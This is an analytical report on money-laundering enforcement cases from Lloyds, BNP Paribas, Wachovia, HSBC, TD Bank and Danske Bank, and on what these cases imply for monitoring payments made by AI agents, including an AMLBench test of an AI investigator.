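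The staff chose their cases from American laundering prosecutions, so the ten banks they studied show how nesting worked but not how common it was. But every foreign bank they interviewed said it could not function without correspondent accounts, and a former offshore banker told them that offshore banks "would die" without them. An authority that controlled access to these accounts could therefore put pressure on banks it had no power to inspect.

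### What the USA PATRIOT Act changed

Senator Carl Levin, who had led the investigation, was already planning a ban on accounts for shell banks. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress included such a ban in the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed that October. Three sections of the act deal with correspondent accounts.

Section 313 prohibits American banks from providing accounts to foreign shell banks, except those affiliated with a regulated bank. American banks must also take reasonable steps to stop other foreign banks that hold accounts with them from giving shell banks access to those accounts.

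Section 312 requires due diligence on foreign correspondent accounts, and more of it for riskier respondents, such as banks with offshore licences. For these, the American bank must find out whether the respondent provides accounts to other foreign banks, and which ones. Banks had rarely asked this before Congress required it. The duty still covers only banks, not their customers, and the American bank depends heavily on what the respondent tells it.

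Under Section 319, if a criminal deposits money with a foreign bank abroad, prosecutors can seize an equivalent sum from that bank's account in the United States. The authorities can also subpoena the foreign bank's records, and if it neither complies nor contests the subpoena, they can order its correspondent to close the account. This works even if the correspondent can't see the hidden customer, because the foreign bank risks losing its own money and its access to dollars. Section 319 seems the cleverest of the three, and it is the easiest to imagine applying to an agent platform.

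Riggs Bank in Washington soon showed the limits of rules about hidden customers. Senate investigators reported in 2004 that Riggs had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money, in part by changing the name on an account, and had handled hundreds of millions of dollars for the rulers and government of Equatorial Guinea with little scrutiny. The authorities fined it $25 million that year, and in 2005 it pleaded guilty to failing to report suspicious transactions. Riggs held these accounts directly and its managers knew who the customers were, so passing more identity data to the bank would have made no difference.

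### How banks removed names from messages

Because American banks screened payments for sanctions, some foreign banks removed the little identifying information that correspondents received. The resulting prosecutions were about sanctions, not laundering in the strict sense, but AML monitoring uses the same names in the same messages.

Lloyds TSB, a British bank, began removing references to Iran from payment messages by hand in 1995. According to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2009), an employee took the payment out of the automated system, printed it and crossed out any mention of the Iranian bank, including all of Field 52, which identifies the bank where a payment originated. A colleague then typed the shortened version back in, so that the payment appeared to come from Lloyds. Over time the bank assigned particular employees to do only this work.

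By 2002 some Lloyds staff feared they were breaking American law. The unit that managed the Iranian accounts suggested that the Iranian banks remove the information themselves. Lloyds told them to put a dot or a hyphen in the field, because its own system would fill a field left empty with the Iranian bank's name. Staff still had to edit some customer payments by hand. Lloyds decided to close the Iranian accounts in 2003 but continued to alter Sudanese payments until 2007. It forfeited $350 million in 2009.

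BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, did this on a much larger scale. It pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to pay about $8.9 billion. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, it moved at least $8.83 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned parties between 2004 and 2012. Until 2004, its written policy on dollar payments included this instruction for messages to American banks: "Do not list in any case the name of Sudanese entities."

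Its Geneva subsidiary also used banks in countries that were not under sanctions, which staff called satellite banks. There were nine by 2005. A Sudanese bank moved dollars to a satellite bank's account in Geneva, which required only an entry in BNP Paribas's own books. The satellite bank then sent the same amount through New York in its own name. This was deliberate nesting, in which the satellite bank's only function was to appear as the customer. Employees often arranged a delay of a day or two between the transfers so that nobody could match them.

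Compliance staff noticed, and one wrote in 2005 that the practice meant "we are circumventing the US embargo". Senior compliance officers in Geneva raised their reservations with executives that September, but a senior executive from Paris dismissed their concerns and asked that nobody take minutes. The bank stopped the Sudanese dollar business in 2007, after the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, started asking questions.

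OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with the bank, which uses somewhat different definitions from the prosecutors', lists 3,897 apparent violations worth $10.2 billion. The average was about $2.6 million per transfer, so editing each one was easily worth an employee's time. Editing payments of a few cents by hand would not be worthwhile, but software can drop a field from millions of them at almost no cost.

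### Cover payments, the 2009 message format and the travel rule

A bank could also keep names from its correspondent without deleting anything, by using a cover payment. The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT Message MT202 COV* (2009) gives the example of a Mr Big, who banks in Brussels and owes $10,500 to a Mr Small, who banks in London. The Brussels bank sends an MT 103, with the names and the invoice number, straight to the London bank. In a second message, it asks its correspondent in New York to pay the dollars to the London bank's correspondent there.

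Before November 2009 the second message was usually an MT 202, which banks also used for payments between themselves. It did not need to name Mr Big or Mr Small, so the New York banks that moved the money could screen only the names of other banks. Most cover payments were made for honest reasons, mainly to save money and avoid delays caused by time differences. But OFAC found that parts of BNP Paribas tended to send the more transparent messages for ordinary customers and cover payments for sanctioned ones.

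The travel rule should have prevented this, but both the American and international versions were written for payments that go from bank to bank as one message. In a cover payment, the names took a different route from the money. The American version, which took effect in 1996, covers transfers of $3,000 or more. The sender's institution must pass on the sender's name, address and account number, the amount and date, the recipient's institution, and whatever it has received about the recipient. Each institution in the middle must pass on the details it receives but need not track down missing ones. FATF adopted the international version in 2001, under which countries may exempt transfers up to $1,000 or €1,000.

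On 21 November 2009, SWIFT introduced the MT 202 COV, a message format with mandatory fields for the original payer and the final recipient. SWIFT rejects messages that leave these fields blank. The Basel Committee also told banks not to choose a message type to hide information. These changes largely closed this particular gap, because a bank that wanted to hide a customer now had to send a false message or the wrong type of message, which is much harder to explain as routine.

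However, SWIFT can check only whether a field is filled in, not whether the entry is true. The new format would probably not have exposed the satellite banks either, since each was the apparent payer in its own transfer. Even a correct name may not show who controls a customer. In another part of the BNP Paribas case, the bank sent $415 million to or through the United States between 2008 and 2012 for a company in Dubai. The messages to American banks included the company's real name but not that an Iranian energy group controlled it. In January 2012 an American bank stopped one payment and asked about the owners. BNP Paribas forwarded the question to the company, received a denial from an email address belonging to the Iranian group, and passed the denial on, although its own file on the company contained a handwritten note, "Iranian ownership". It then processed another 64 payments.

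### An agent platform as a respondent bank

An agent platform that pays from its own account on behalf of many principals is in the position of a respondent bank. The institution that provides the account sees one customer making many payments. A sub-agent (an agent that another agent hires for part of a job) can add a second layer.

Suppose a design firm asks its agent, on Platform A, for a report on competitors. The agent hires a research agent on Platform B, which buys company records over x402, paying from a wallet that Platform B holds with a regulated wallet company. The firm corresponds to the importer, Platform A to Island Bank, Platform B to Regional Bank and the wallet company to New York Bank. If nobody adds anything to the standard messages, less information reaches each successive company, roughly as follows.

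| Handover | What normally passes on | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Design firm to Platform A | the firm's account details, its instruction and its spending limit | who owns the firm, unless the platform asks |
| Platform A to Platform B | the task, a fee and perhaps an identifier for the agent | the firm's name and the limit it set |
| Platform B to the wallet company | the seller's address and the amount | Platform A, the task and the reason for the purchase |
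| Wallet company to the blockchain | both wallet addresses, the amount, a validity period, a one-time number and a signature | Platform B's name, which only the wallet company can supply |

The signed authorisation behind an x402 payment has no field for a name. The description of the purchase travels separately, in the web traffic between the agent and the seller's server. This is close to the old cover payment, in which the detailed message went directly to the recipient's side and the intermediaries handled a transfer without those details. The travel rule does not help, even where it covers the firms involved, because payments of a few cents are far below its thresholds.

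Card payments are easier to trace to the customer, because the bank that issued the card has identified them. That advantage disappears if the platform pays for all its clients with its own company card, because the bank has then identified only the platform.

The comparison with banks makes agent platforms look better regulated than they may be. A respondent bank has a licence, a supervisor and its own duty to identify customers, even if it does this badly, while an agent platform may have none of these. A sub-agent may exist for only a few minutes, and it cannot answer questions afterwards. The American bank that held up BNP Paribas's payment in 2012 had time to ask for information, but a wallet company that completes a payment in about a second needs it beforehand.

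In other respects agents should be easier to police than banks were, because software can attach the relevant part of an instruction to each payment at almost no cost. Cryptographic signatures would also have defeated the Lloyds method. Deleting Field 52 left no trace because nothing tied it to the rest of the message, whereas any edit to a signed mandate invalidates the signature. But an intermediary can still discard the mandate and send the payment without it, or issue a new mandate in its own name, as the satellite banks in effect did. The institution at the end of the chain has to refuse payments that arrive without the details, just as SWIFT rejects blank fields. Developers are working on credentials meant to survive handovers, but these help only if someone requires them.

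Surviving identity data would also do little about a hijacked agent, since it would only identify the honest principal.

### Community Federal Savings Bank and the 2026 guidance

A recent case at a small New York bank is evidence that the problem has persisted despite the rules against it. Community Federal Savings Bank had about $866 million in assets and provided the banking services behind the dollar accounts of Wise, a money transfer company, and a prepaid card for the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. Its payment processing business had grown quickly since 2020. On 24 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) ordered it to rebuild its AML programme.

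The OCC's *Consent Order* found that the bank did not understand what some payment customers did or why they sent the money. In various instances the bank had also failed to determine whether it held correspondent accounts for foreign financial institutions. This failure is more basic than the ones the Senate staff described, because a bank has to know that a customer is a respondent before it can ask about nesting, as section 312 may require. The mistake is easier to make than it sounds, because the rules under section 312 also cover foreign money transmitters. A foreign payments company that moves its customers' money through an American bank may therefore need the same treatment as a foreign bank, even though it looks like an ordinary business client.

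Unlike the Bank of New York in the 1990s, this bank had an automated system for reviewing activity. But the system automatically closed a very high percentage of alerts, including some that staff should have examined. The OCC did not allege that anyone had laundered money, and it described its concerns as largely unrelated to digital-asset customers. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. A single small bank is limited evidence, but its business of holding accounts for companies that serve many customers of their own is probably the closest existing model for how agent platforms will get access to banks.

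The authorities evidently still consider nesting a problem. In November 2026 federal examiners described how banks can determine whether foreign correspondents give other institutions access to their accounts (PYMNTS, *How Better Payment Details Help Banks Screen Crypto Exposure*, 2026). The Treasury had also sanctioned eight Canadian currency dealers, many of which had dealt with sanctioned Iranian cryptocurrency exchanges.

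Proposed stablecoin rules may leave a similar gap. They would require issuers to verify the identity of customers who deal directly with them, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). An agent that receives its tokens from a platform would usually not be a direct customer of the issuer.

### Prediction: the account provider will take the blame

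When criminals move money through agent platforms, the authorities will mostly blame the bank or wallet company that provided the account, even though it could not see the users, unless identity data stays with the payment at every handover. The failures in correspondent banking occurred because the institution that provided access was not the one that knew the customer, and it earned fees with little of its own money at risk. The same is true of agent payments from pooled accounts. It is particularly true of prepaid wallets, because a wallet company that never lends has as little motive to investigate as a correspondent that only sold wire transfers.

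The settlements with Lloyds and BNP Paribas punished the banks that altered messages and treated the American banks as victims of deception. The Bank of New York and Community Federal, however, got into trouble for not asking questions they could have asked. These cases suggest that an account provider should be fairly safe if it demands the principal's details and receives convincing lies, but not if it never asks.

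The comparison is weakest on whether authorities could pursue anyone besides the account provider. BNP Paribas was a rich bank that needed access to dollars, so prosecutors could make it pay. An agent platform may be small, foreign or unregulated, which makes the licensed account provider the easier target. But if lawmakers required platforms to identify principals themselves, some of the blame would move to the platforms. Account providers might also respond by refusing to serve platforms at all, much as many banks withdrew from correspondent banking.

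No authority seems to have penalised a bank or wallet company over payments by AI agents so far, so the evidence for the prediction is indirect. The Community Federal order supports it, since the OCC acted against the bank and not the companies behind its payment volume. But American policy may be moving the other way. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that when a bank has set up an adequate programme but runs it badly, regulators should act only on significant or systemic failures. That could spare account providers whose programmes are reasonable on paper but miss some hidden users.

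The prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2030, most enforcement actions over laundering through pooled agent accounts had penalised the platforms and not the account providers. The condition about identity data could fail separately if regulators regularly punished account providers that had received accurate details of every principal and checked them properly, because preserving the data would not have been enough to protect them.

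## Monitoring that missed or ignored the warnings, 2004–2026

Wachovia, HSBC and TD Bank are among the best-documented failures of transaction monitoring. The defense that a correspondent bank never saw the final customer covers only part of what went wrong, because much of the evidence was in the banks' own records. The banks had chosen not to screen it or employed too few people to read the alerts, and sometimes staff knew what was going on but the accounts stayed open.

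### From a payment to a report

A large bank can't have a person look at every payment, so software filters them first. The basic tool is a rule, which banks call a scenario. For the drug wholesaler's car washes, a scenario might raise an alert whenever a small business deposits more than $60,000 in cash in a month. Other scenarios flag money that leaves an account soon after it arrives, or payments to risky countries. Many banks also use statistical models, which score how much a customer's activity differs from the customer's past activity or from that of similar customers.

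Analysts close most alerts. For the rest, an investigator goes through the account's history before the bank decides whether to file a report.

Banks also have to choose which payments go through the software and where to set the thresholds. A $60,000 threshold raises no alert about a launderer who deposits $55,000, but lowering it to $20,000 would have analysts spend their days reviewing legitimate businesses such as car washes. Banks are supposed to check their choice with threshold testing, in which analysts sample activity just below the threshold to see whether any of it should have been reported. Without such tests, a bank learns little about what it is missing, because a suspicious payment that goes undetected produces no alert and no backlog.

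Reviewing alerts takes a lot of staff time, so the easiest way to save money is to produce fewer of them.

### Wachovia set its alerts to suit its staff

Wachovia held correspondent accounts for Mexican currency exchange houses. American investigators found that at least $110 million in drug money had gone through these accounts, and that almost $13 million had passed through Wachovia accounts to buy aircraft for drug smugglers, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's case summary, *United States of America v. Wachovia Bank*. In March 2010 the bank forfeited $110 million and paid a $50 million fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

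Wachovia handled more than six million wires a month for foreign banks. Its monitoring system produced around 300 alerts a month for these wires, and sometimes as few as 80. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010), the bank routinely adjusted the system to match the number of alerts to the staff available to review them. Wachovia neither admitted nor denied this.

Each alert covered a foreign bank's activity rather than a single wire. The average alert contained 1,400 transactions, and the largest contained 30,000. So 300 alerts would have covered about 420,000 wires, or 7% of the month's total, and an analyst had to find the bad ones among them. After Wachovia removed the cap in April 2009, the number of alerts at times exceeded 500, a smaller increase than one might expect. Bundling so many wires into each alert probably did at least as much harm as the cap.

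In May 2005 Wachovia began letting foreign banks deposit cheques by sending digital images of them, but it never wrote the code to include these deposits in its AML monitoring of cheques. Over two years about six million cheques went without adequate monitoring. FinCEN valued them at nearly $47 billion, and the OCC at about $41 billion. The bank discovered the omission only when it investigated more than $1 billion in sequentially numbered cheques from one customer of a foreign bank.

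People noticed things that the software missed. According to The Nation's *The Wachovia Whistleblower*, Martin Woods, a money laundering reporting officer at Wachovia, had already received a reprimand for trying to freeze other suspect accounts when he began reporting the exchange houses in 2006. He had spotted large runs of traveller's cheques with sequential numbers and dubious signatures. In 2008 a different unit cleared a backlog of some 5,000 cash alerts by closing them once the bank had filed the routine cash report, without asking whether the activity was suspicious. In a later sample of 100, 85 showed signs of suspicious activity.

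Wachovia eventually went back through its records and filed over 4,300 suspicious activity reports, many of them late. The OCC ordered the bank to base its software settings on risk, not on "staffing constraints".

### HSBC had four people for 14,000 alerts a month

From 2003 to 2006, HSBC's American bank was under a written agreement with its regulators that required better monitoring. Once the agreement ended, the bank cut back on monitoring. According to the Justice Department's statement of facts, which HSBC accepted as part of a deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012, the bank's monitoring system sorted countries into four risk categories and generally skipped wires from customers in the two lowest-risk ones. This excluded more than $200 trillion in wires between 2006 and 2009. HSBC put Mexico in the lowest-risk category until May 2009, although the State Department had listed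 it as a primary laundering concern since 2000. As a result, the system skipped $670 billion in wires from HSBC's Mexican subsidiary.

The wires that HSBC did screen generated 13,000 to 15,000 alerts a month, and in March 2008 four employees reviewed them. If each employee worked 21 eight-hour days a month, they would have about three minutes per alert. HSBC later had around 430 people doing this work.

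The low ratings and the small staff were probably connected. HSBC processed roughly two million wires a month, screened less than a third of them, and generated about one alert for every 50 it screened. If the skipped wires had raised alerts at the same rate, the four reviewers would have faced more than 40,000 alerts a month. Wires from genuinely low-risk countries would have raised fewer. Prosecutors did not allege that HSBC rated Mexico low to save on reviewers, but a realistic rating would have been expensive.

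Senior HSBC executives froze AML staffing in 2007 to raise the bank's return on equity. The AML director left that year, and the head of compliance took over the job on top of her own. Employees found that managers discouraged requests for more staff, and they stopped asking. "AML has gone down the hole in the past 18 months," a senior compliance executive said in October 2009. By 2010 the backlog of unreviewed alerts had reached 17,000, according to ProPublica, which took the figure from the Senate's investigation of the bank.

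The bank also bought surplus dollar notes from banks abroad, and it had no automated monitoring for this business. One or two compliance officers looked after 500 to 600 customers. In July 2006 the bank stopped its regular monthly reviews of notes from its own affiliates. Less than three months earlier, FinCEN had warned that traffickers were smuggling cash into Mexico and sending it back through Mexican institutions. Between July 2006 and the end of 2008, the bank bought $9.4 billion in notes from HSBC Mexico.

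HSBC Mexico received much plainer warnings. In February 2008 officials told its chief executive that Mexican police had a recording of a drug lord recommending the bank for laundering. Senior business executives repeatedly overruled the AML committee when it wanted to close accounts. In December 2008 some 675 accounts were waiting to be closed on suspicion of laundering, including 16 that the bank had approved for closure in 2005. Customers were still using these accounts in 2009. Group executives in London knew about the Mexican problems but did not explain them to HSBC's American bank, which let through at least $881 million in drug money.

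### TD Bank's "flat cost paradigm"

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in 2024 in a settlement worth $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. From January 2018 to April 2024, TD did not run 92% of its transactions by number, or 74% by value, through its monitoring software. These transactions totalled $18.3 trillion, according to the Justice Department's statement of facts, which the bank accepted. TD had excluded most cheques, transfers between its own accounts, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the American system for payroll, bills and other routine transfers. Much of this activity was surely harmless, but the exclusions also meant that one laundering group could deposit $122 million in cash in one TD account and move nearly all of it to others without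 triggering an alert.

TD added no monitoring scenarios between 2014 and 2022 and removed at least nine. Around 2011 it had switched off its scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, but left them off until late 2022. One of them would have raised about 161 alerts on the laundering group's main account.

TD's senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy the bank called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its American AML programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its American bank's profits rose about 26%. In 2019 the chief AML officer wrote of a "historical underspend". He blamed old technology for the lack of new monitoring scenarios. That was probably part of the problem, but the bank didn't set up effective manual checks in the meantime.

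TD also stopped checking whether its monitoring thresholds missed suspicious transactions. In February 2018, another American bank settled with prosecutors, partly because it had abandoned this kind of testing. A TD executive assured colleagues that TD did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold, but TD had effectively stopped by then. Over the next five years, it tested one of its roughly 40 monitoring scenarios.

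Branch staff at TD noticed the deposits of Da Ying Sze, who moved about $474 million through the bank. He sometimes deposited millions of dollars in cash in a day, into other people's accounts, and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. In February 2021 a branch employee asked, "How is that not money laundering", and a back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Some staff had filed internal reports about him. The team that received them was understaffed, and in August 2020 it began telling branches not to file again about certain known customers unless the activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several employees concluded that the bank was comfortable with the deposits. An executive also received regular reports that identified his network's purchases as extreme outliers, but she didn't read them carefully because she assumed that colleagues were getting them too.

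TD's response to suspicious withdrawals in Colombia is the clearest evidence that detection was not the main obstacle. In 2019 TD's own analysts worked out that launderers were depositing money in American accounts and withdrawing it from Colombian cash machines. They recommended staff training, a search for corrupt insiders and a review of account-opening rules. TD adopted none of these measures for 18 months because of the staff they would require and their effect on the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia on TD cards rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. Law enforcement later found that five employees had been helping the launderers.

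After deciding to drop a customer, TD took nearly four months on average to close the account. For much of the period, one employee handled thousands of these requests a year. These customers moved another $5.16 billion before TD closed their accounts.

### Canaccord and EagleBank in 2026

In a smaller but similar case in March 2026, FinCEN fined Canaccord Genuity $80 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer. Canaccord was well placed to notice manipulation because it continually bought and sold certain shares. According to Gibson Dunn, FinCEN found that the firm, whose AML programme was under-resourced, had failed to report suspicious trading by numerous high-risk customers in time.

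EagleBank agreed in June to pay about $9.7 million over favoured clients who were kiting cheques, which means spending money they didn't have during the days a cheque takes to clear. Its compliance staff had caught them, but the chief executive and the chief credit officer repeatedly overrode attempts to close the accounts, so better software would have made little difference.

### Why most alerts are false

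These banks behaved badly, but they also had to find a small number of criminal payments among millions of honest ones. Suppose a payment firm handles 10 million payments a day, of which 1,000 are criminal. (TD Bank averaged about seven million transactions a day, so the size is realistic.) If the firm's software catches 90% of the criminal payments and flags only 1% of the honest ones, it will raise 900 true alerts a day and 99,990 false ones.

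The table shows what happens if agents multiply the number of payments by ten, if their unfamiliar behaviour raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, or both. It assumes that the criminal share of payments stays the same and that an analyst needs ten minutes per alert.

| Invented case | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share true | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million payments, 1% false alarms | 900 | 99,990 | 0.89% | 2,100 |
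| 100 million payments, 1% false alarms | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.89% | 21,000 |
| 10 million payments, 5% false alarms | 900 | 499,950 | 0.18% | 10,400 |
| 100 million payments, 5% false alarms | 9,000 | 4,999,500 | 0.18% | 104,000 |

A firm would raise its thresholds, as Wachovia did, or stop screening some kinds of payment, as TD did, rather than hire 104,000 analysts. To get back to about 100,000 alerts a day, the firm in the last row would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%. Unless its software also improved, it would lose many true alerts as well.

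Real systems usually group payments by customer, so a thousand tiny purchases by one agent might produce one alert. Grouping reduces the number of alerts, but the analyst then has a thousand payments to read for one alert, the same problem Wachovia's analysts had.

### What normal behaviour looks like for an agent

The 5% is a guess, but there are good reasons to expect trouble. Banks train their fraud models on the payments of human customers, who sleep, use a familiar phone and rarely buy from 40 new sellers in a minute. A legitimate research agent might make all its purchases at 3 a.m. from a data centre, paying identical amounts to sellers its principal has never heard of. In a person's account, that pattern suggests a stolen card. AML scenarios have a similar weakness, because an agent's account that receives a budget and spends it within seconds looks like one that exists only to pass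 money on.

Rules based on dollar amounts would err in the other direction. TD Bank made this mistake with Zelle, a service for instant payments between individuals, which it began offering in 2017. The bank eventually added Zelle to two monitoring scenarios designed for wires, which raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. But personal customers could send only $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so according to the Justice Department the scenarios covered activity that effectively couldn't occur. TD told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle. Agent payments could stay below the same thresholds. The wallet that Bitquery found, which paid about seven tenths of a cent three times a second, would have sent around $8,900 in five days.

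A firm that wants few alerts can therefore apply its old dollar thresholds to agents and report full coverage while detecting almost nothing.

To build a baseline for agents, a bank would first need reliable labels for which payments come from them, since it can't learn what is normal for agents it can't identify. It would then need to separate the agents by task. TD applied the same thresholds to a Fortune 500 company and a sole trader, and using one baseline for a shopping agent and an agent that pays factory invoices would work about as poorly. The mandate could help because it records what the principal expected the agent to buy.

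An agent's history is also a less dependable guide than a person's, because the behavior of thousands of agents may change at once if a platform updates its language model overnight. A bank will get many false alerts if it treats every change as suspicious, but it may miss a hijacking if it quickly accepts new behavior as normal. The bank would probably need to know which model version each agent runs and compare the agent with others doing similar work.

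Finally, training a monitoring model requires examples of criminal agents, and hardly any have been confirmed. The public data on honest agents aren't much better. Ling and colleagues judged about a fifth of x402 settlements on Base to be fictitious, so a model trained on that traffic would learn to treat circular payments as normal.

### Could AI review the alerts?

AI could also do the reviewing. Analysts mostly gather records, compare them with the customer's file and write up a decision, and language models are good at this sort of work. A payment firm could in principle add AI reviewers as fast as its payment volume grows.

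A recent test of a related skill gave mixed results. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used 24 cryptocurrency cases from 2018 to 2025, mostly thefts, with 5.05 million Ethereum transfer records. An AI agent started each case with a few known transfers. It could look up accounts and transactions, decide which trail to follow, and stop at any point within a limit of 50 rounds of queries. It then submitted the transfers it considered part of the case, and the researchers compared them with labels from two earlier studies.

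Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent found 59.7% of the relevant transfers on average (its recall), and 80.8% of the transfers it submitted were correct on average (its precision). In the three largest cases, recall fell below 2%. The theft from the exchange Bybit involved 199,518 relevant transfers, and the agent submitted 2,085. Nearly all of those were correct, but it had stopped before exploring most branches. In the BadgerDAO case, it retrieved every relevant transfer but submitted only six transfers, and the only correct one was the transfer the researchers had given it at the start.

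Some of this looks fixable. Fu and colleagues suggest keeping a list of unexplored branches so that the agent doesn't stop too early, and a higher limit on rounds might help. Some of the transfers the agent left out were worth nothing, so omitting them was arguably sensible. The harder problem is that the benchmark tests a different job from reviewing alerts. Every benchmark case contains a real crime and gives the agent a genuine lead, whereas an alert reviewer mostly has to recognise, quickly and correctly, that nothing is wrong.

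Suppose that, in the last row of the table, an AI reviewer wrongly closes 10% of the true alerts. If it correctly closes 95% of the false ones, people still have to review about 258,000 alerts a day, well over twice the original load. If it closes 99%, they have to review about 58,000, fewer than before agents arrived. The workload returns to its original level at around 98%. Whether volume will overwhelm review therefore depends on a few percentage points in the AI's accuracy, and it would be unwise to assume that models won't reach the accuracy needed.

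The automatic closures at Community Federal Savings Bank provide some real-world evidence, though it is unclear from the OCC's order whether the system used a language model. A bank can clear any backlog with automatic closures, but to know whether they were right, it would have to pay people to recheck a sample. That is much like the threshold testing that TD dropped.

### Prediction: volume will outgrow review, and money will matter more than technology

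As agent payments grow, firms will screen or properly review a shrinking share of them, and when monitoring fails, it will usually be because the firm didn't want to pay for it or lose customers over it. Each of the three big banks paid for its own monitoring and had its own revenue at stake, and outsiders could not easily see what it missed. The same is true of firms that handle agent payments, and their margins are worse. If an analyst costs $30 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $5, which is about the total value of 16 average x402 payments. HSBC and TD could easily have afforded more reviewers, but a young platform competing for market share may not be able to.

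Cheap AI review is the most important difference from the earlier cases, and it makes the forecast about volume much less certain than the one about money. It would not remove the commercial problem, because accurate reviews would identify more customers to drop. TD's analysts understood the Colombian withdrawals in 2019, but the bank kept the business. Outsiders can also see stablecoin payments on public ledgers, whereas they could never see HSBC's wires, so neglect may be harder to hide.

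The historical record probably exaggerates the role of tight budgets, too. To convict a bank of failing to maintain an AML programme, prosecutors must show that it acted wilfully, and emails about budgets are good evidence of that. A well-funded system that didn't work is less likely to lead to a criminal case.

No authority seems to have brought a monitoring case over agent payments as of late 2026. Canaccord and EagleBank show that the old pressures persist at conventional firms. Community Federal, whose payments business grew faster than its controls, is a closer match to agent payments. FinCEN's proposal of April 2026 would give firms more freedom over AML budgets. Gibson Dunn quotes it as ruling out "regulatory second-guessing" of reasonable decisions about resources. Some firms would use that freedom to drop useless monitoring scenarios and fund better ones, but the rule would also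 make a flat budget easier to defend.

The forecast about volume is wrong if, by the end of 2029, examinations or audits of the largest agent payment firms show that payments have grown at least tenfold, that the firms still screen nearly all of them without capped alerts or growing backlogs, and that rechecked samples support the firms' decisions to close alerts. The forecast about money is wrong if, by the end of 2031, supervisors trace most of the serious monitoring failures in agent payments to adequately funded systems that missed the activity, at firms where nobody had overruled or ignored a warning. Supervisors' findings would be a fairer test than criminal cases because they don't depend on proof of wilfulness.

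## Customers who pass the checks but do not exist: shell companies and synthetic identities, 2007–2026

Transaction monitoring compares payments with what a bank believes about its customer, so it works badly when the customer's file is wrong. A common reason is that the customer is a shell company, one with no real business. Shell companies are legal, and a buyer can set one up online within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls the company, may hide behind a nominee. A nominee is a professional stand-in who might be the director of hundreds of companies without knowing what they do.

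### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired its Estonian business in 2007. Over the next nine years the business served about 10,000 customers from outside Estonia. On paper they came from 90 countries, most often Russia, the United Kingdom and the British Virgin Islands. They never made up more than about 4% of the branch's customers, but in 2013 they produced 99% of its profits before credit losses.

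About €200 billion flowed through their accounts, and the branch processed $160 billion for them through American banks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The €200 billion is the total of all these customers' payments, though people often quote it as the amount laundered. By September 2018, investigators hired by the bank had examined the 6,200 riskiest customers and cleared only a few. They expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious but could not establish how much of the money was criminal. Danske Bank accepts that it had many customers it should never have taken on. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud American banks and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

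The branch had identity procedures, and its managers assured head office that a committee led by the branch's own head of AML approved each of these customers. But according to the plea agreement published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the Estonian regulator found "no evidence" that the branch followed its written procedures. In early 2014, auditors from Copenhagen confirmed within a few days of arriving that some customers were shell companies with false or insufficient information in their files.

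One auditor noticed that the relationship managers seemed to know more about the customers than they had put in the files. One manager had told an American correspondent bank that some customers were shell companies whose owners wanted to stay anonymous. So the owners were missing from the files partly because staff preferred to leave them out, which a better form would not have fixed.

Public records would have helped the bank spot such customers. In late 2013 a senior employee turned whistleblower reported that several British customers had moved millions of dollars through the branch while telling the British companies register that they had no income or holdings. The bank's investigators later put about 1,700 customers in a similar category, with declared revenues that did not match their payments. They classed another 3,500 as suspicious mainly because they shared addresses or other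 details that had themselves raised suspicion. Fifty-three Danish partnerships shared seven Copenhagen addresses. Many of these customers might have looked acceptable to someone reading one file at a time, and could be exposed only by comparing their files with others or with an outside record.

### Closing the company and keeping the owner

In December 2011 the American correspondent bank asked about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with sanctioned parties. The relationship manager named the owner. When the bank asked whether there was any more information about the company or its affiliates, she answered "no", although the owner had three other accounts at the branch. In February 2012 the correspondent bank refused to handle more payments for the company, and she replied that it no longer had an account. This was true, but the company had closed the account itself, and the owner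 kept banking through three other shell companies.

Branch staff had already told the correspondent in 2008 that they encouraged customers who attracted its attention to divide their business among two or three entities. The correspondent objected, and Danske executives told it that it had misunderstood. When one of the correspondent's employees eventually learned that the branch had dropped companies but kept their owners as customers, she began requiring any bank that said it had dropped a customer to confirm in writing that it had dropped the beneficial owner too. This control costs almost nothing and is perhaps the most useful one to come out of the whole case.

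After the whistleblower's warning, Danske chose to wind the business down gradually, and another $40 billion or so passed through the United States between 2014 and 2016.

### Asking thousands of firms for an anonymous company

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers to study how often identity checks fail across many firms. For *Global Shell Games*, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. They wrote as consultants who wanted a company and preferred not to identify themselves, and they randomly varied details such as the customer's home country.

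International rules require these firms to identify their customers. But in 48% of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in well-known tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The researchers concluded that the firms were remarkably insensitive to even obvious signs of criminal risk.

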